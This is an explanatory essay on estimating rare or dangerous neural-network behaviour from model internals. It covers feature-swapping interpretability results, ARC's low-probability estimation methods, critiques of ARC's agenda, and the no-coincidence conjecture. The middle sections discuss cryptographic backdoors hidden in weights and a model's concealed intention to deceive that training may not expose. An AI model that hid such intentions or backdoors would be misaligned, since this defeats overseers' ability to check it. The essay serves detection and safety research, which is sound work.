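Nobody can yet calculate a large model's accuracy from its weights, but researchers have predicted individual behaviours from its internal activity. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal features that represented Texas and appeared to lead to the answer, Austin. If so, replacing them with the features for California should change the answer to Sacramento, and it did.

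In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery. The distance that fine-tuning moved a model along one of these directions was a good predictor of how strongly the model then showed the trait.

These methods require running the model because they measure its activity on particular prompts. They also explain only part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

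### Rare outputs of language models

Before studying random networks, ARC tried to estimate how often small language models produce a particular token. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes tests on models with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random input. The target tokens appeared between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually have missed the target token.

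The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which makes the rare output more common in the sample and then corrects for this. For example, if a certain word makes the output more likely, we can choose inputs with that word 1,000 times as often as usual and count each success among them as one thousandth of a success. ARC's methods decided which inputs to favour by using the model's gradients, which show how changing an input token would affect the output.

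Another method fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates from it. The best version splits the activity just before the output into two parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part would then turn 65,000 runs into over four billion artificial cases. This method was less accurate than importance sampling, but both did better than ordinary sampling.

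Importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that produces the output. ARC gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that gives a particular code is infeasible, but if we treat the codes as random, we can easily estimate that code's probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

The experiments covered only single tokens and inputs whose tokens were independent of one another. Dangerous behaviour is more likely to involve long texts or a series of actions.

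### Which facts need an explanation?

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that its plan can succeed with models trained on real-world data. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he considers a language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama". These words go together because of American history, but the model has learned only that they do. Anyone explaining the model must therefore accept some facts without explaining them. But if they also accept without explanation that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, their explanation is useless for safety. Matolcsi knows of no good way to decide which facts can be left unexplained.

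An explanation of limited length also can't cover everything, so something has to determine what it includes. One reply is that training already solves a similar problem, since nobody tells a model which facts to memorise and which to derive from general rules. Matolcsi answered that training favours whatever improves the model's predictions. A hidden intention to deceive might not affect performance during training, so an explanation built the same way might leave it out.

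Another reply is that ARC can first study systems without real-world data, such as programs that learn a board game. If ARC fails to explain those, facts about the world can't be the reason. The AlgZoo networks are such systems because their inputs are random numbers. ARC's difficulties with the 432-weight network therefore show that serious obstacles remain even without the one that worries Matolcsi most.

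For models that do use real-world data, Winer suggests using samples to learn what people ask, because nobody has optimised the world to deceive us, and analysing the weights to predict how the model responds. He adds that ARC has spent very little time on this.

### Hidden behaviour and the no-coincidence conjecture

The strongest evidence against relying on the weights is that cryptography can hide behaviour in them, as in the backdoors constructed by Goldwasser and colleagues. Winer accepts this, and it is one reason ARC wants to follow a network's training instead of starting from the trained network.

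ARC's hope depends on what it calls the no-coincidence principle, the idea that any behaviour too surprising to be chance has a structural reason. In 2025, Eric Neyman of ARC proposed a precise version for reversible circuits, which turn strings of bits into strings of the same length, with no two inputs giving the same output. We can expect a randomly chosen circuit on 30 bits to turn about a thousand of the strings that end in ten zeros into strings that also end in ten zeros. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if a circuit did this to none of them.

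The conjecture is that every circuit of this kind, of any size, has a short explanation that an efficient program can check. The program has to reject nearly all random circuits, whatever explanation comes with them.

If something similar holds for neural networks, it would limit how much cryptography can hide. If a network never produced a forbidden output that a comparable random network sometimes would, there would be a short, checkable reason for this, even if someone had scrambled the weights. A developer could refuse to use a network that came without such a reason.

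But the conjecture is unproved, and it implies only that the explanation exists. People who train a network might be able to record the explanation during training. Someone who receives the finished weights without the explanation may have no feasible way to find it.

### Static analysis or abstract simulation?

Cumulant propagation counts as static analysis because it never runs the network. Like a simulation, it goes through the layers in order, but at each layer it updates a summary of all possible inputs instead of the values for one input.

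Interval bound propagation also works through the layers this way, but its bounds hold for every input in a region. An estimate from cumulant propagation has no such guarantee. If it puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a trillion, it could be wrong because the method missed the structure that makes a catastrophe likely. Cumulant propagation therefore can't replace a sound checker, but it may give useful estimates where a checker's bounds are too loose.

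We can use the same approach to predict how many cells of an automaton will be 1. Wu and colleagues list the average behaviour of cellular automata as an open problem for methods like theirs. Suppose each cell in the starting row of Rule 110 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Five of the eight neighbourhoods give a 1, so after one step the expected share of 1s is 5/8, or 62.5%. If we treat the cells as independent, we get 61.5% for the second step. The correct figure is 17/32, or about 53.1%. The estimate is wrong because neighbouring cells depend on some of the same starting cells, and a better method would have to track this dependence.

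Estimating the share of 1s after a million steps this way would still take a million updates to the summary. Propagation can save us from running many different starting rows, but it doesn't skip any steps, so its success would not show that the automaton is reducible. A language model generating text poses a similar problem, because each new token requires another pass through the same weights. ARC has not solved this problem even for random recurrent networks, which also apply the same weights at every step and which it expects to be much harder than the random networks it has handled so far.
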